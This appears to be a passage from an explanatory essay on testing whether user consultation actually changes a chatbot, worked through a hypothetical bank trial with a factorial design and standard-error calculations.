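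How many copies of each version the developer needs depends on how much training runs vary. Suppose copies trained on the same input differ by a standard deviation of 2 points on some test. With three copies of each version, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

2 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 1.6 points

The two versions would have to differ by about 4.5 points for the result to be statistically significant. A smaller difference could easily be due to chance, even if it matched what users had asked for.

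Affected users who had no part in the consultation should test the two versions, since participants might recognize their own suggestions in the answers. Testing with people who weren't consulted can also show whether the change helps the wider group that the participants were supposed to represent.

### A worked trial

Suppose a bank has consulted customers about its chatbot and trained a new version with their input. It recruits 1,600 other customers and randomly gives half of them the new version and half the comparison version. Half of each group also hears that customers took part. After a month, the bank offers everyone a choice between keeping the chatbot and going back to the telephone help desk. These invented figures show how many keep the chatbot, with 400 people in each cell:

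| | Not told | Told | Effect of telling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison version | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| New version | 57% | 69% | +12 points |
| Effect of the new version | +7 points | +7 points | |

The changed model adds 7 points to acceptance, and telling people about the participation adds 12. If the bank had simply launched the new version with an announcement, it would have seen acceptance rise from 50% to 69% and might have credited customers' input with the full 19-point improvement.

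Each of these effects compares 800 people with another 800. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 0.25, so the standard error is about:

√(0.25/800 + 0.25/800) = 0.025, or 2.5 points

The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 2 to 12 points for the new version and 7 to 17 for the telling. Both effects are probably real, but the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so the trial doesn't establish that telling has the larger effect. These calculations treat each version as a single model, so the uncertainty would be greater if copies of the same version varied much.

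Telling people adds 12 points in both rows of the table, so there is no interaction, which would mean that the effect of telling depends on which version people use. If 79% of the people who were told about the new version had kept it, telling would have added 22 points for the new version and 12 for the comparison version, an interaction of 10 points. That might happen if customers notice whether the chatbot has improved and find the announcement more convincing when it has. If telling helped the comparison version more, the reason might be that more people already liked the new version, which left fewer to win over.

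The standard error of the interaction is about 5 points, twice that of the main effects. So even if the estimate is zero, the true interaction could be anywhere from about −10 to +10 points. To measure it as precisely as the main effects, the bank would need four times as many people, or 6,400.

The message also has to be true for both versions. The bank could say that customers had reviewed the chatbot's answers and suggested changes, but people using the comparison version would probably assume that the bank had made those changes. In effect, the bank would be telling 400 people about a consultation that hadn't changed the chatbot they used, so it should explain this to them afterwards.

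The bank should also check whether customers' problems stayed solved, because the 7 points might come only from a friendlier tone.

A system that makes decisions about people needs a further check, because people may rate it as fairer when it decides in their favor. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked online workers to judge an algorithm that supposedly decided who earned a valuable qualification. They randomly told each worker that they had passed or failed, and varied whether the algorithm made more errors for some demographic groups. Passing raised workers' ratings of the algorithm's fairness more than the absence of group bias did. So if a new loan system approves more applicants, people may call it fairer for that reason alone. Researchers could control for this by showing people invented decisions with the same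 share of approvals for each version.

### Separating the raters from the setting

The trial can show that customers' input changed the model, but not whether the reason was who the customers were or where they gave their ratings. To find out, the bank could copy the barley design, in which farmers and a breeder selected in both places. It would train four versions on equal numbers of ratings:

| | On a test page | During real use |
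|---|---|---|
| Hired raters | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Customers | Version 3 | Version 4 |

If versions 1 and 3 behave alike but differ from versions 2 and 4, the setting matters more than the raters, and the bank could improve its ratings without recruiting more customers. If only version 4 differs from the others, customers may have something to add that they can't express on a test page.

Version 2 is the hardest to build because a hired rater who asks the chatbot about their own overdraft becomes an affected user, at least for that conversation. The bank could instead ask hired raters to follow real customers' conversations, with permission, and rate each answer when the customer does, using the same information. This would reproduce only part of the setting, because the raters wouldn't have to live with the results.

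Telling half the people about the participation would turn the four versions into eight cells. With 400 people in each cell, the trial would need 3,200 people, and the standard error of each main effect would fall to about 1.8 points. The bank would also need 12 training runs to produce three copies of each version.

### Costs, and signs that only acceptance changed

Besides the training runs, the bank would have to pay for the extra ratings and the staff time to keep the log. For a month, it would also have to give some customers a version it believes is worse. A smaller developer could test only the most disputed changes. If users' input affected only the chatbot's written instructions, the developer could swap the instructions without training anything. Fulay and colleagues note that a citizens' assembly often has only 100 to 200 members and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A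 developer that has spent that much on consultation has good reason to spend a little more to find out whether the advice had any effect.

The following results together would suggest that participation had changed nothing but acceptance:

- The log contains no adopted request that wasn't already in the default.
- The versions trained with and without users' input differ no more than copies trained on the same input.
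- Affected people who took no part get equally good results from both versions, and accept them equally when nobody mentions the participation.
- Telling people about the participation raises acceptance of both versions by about the same amount.

A small trial could produce most of these results by chance even if users had made a difference. In the bank's trial, if the estimated effect of the new version were zero, the true effect could still be a gain or loss of 5 points. The bank should decide beforehand what size of change is too small to matter, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.
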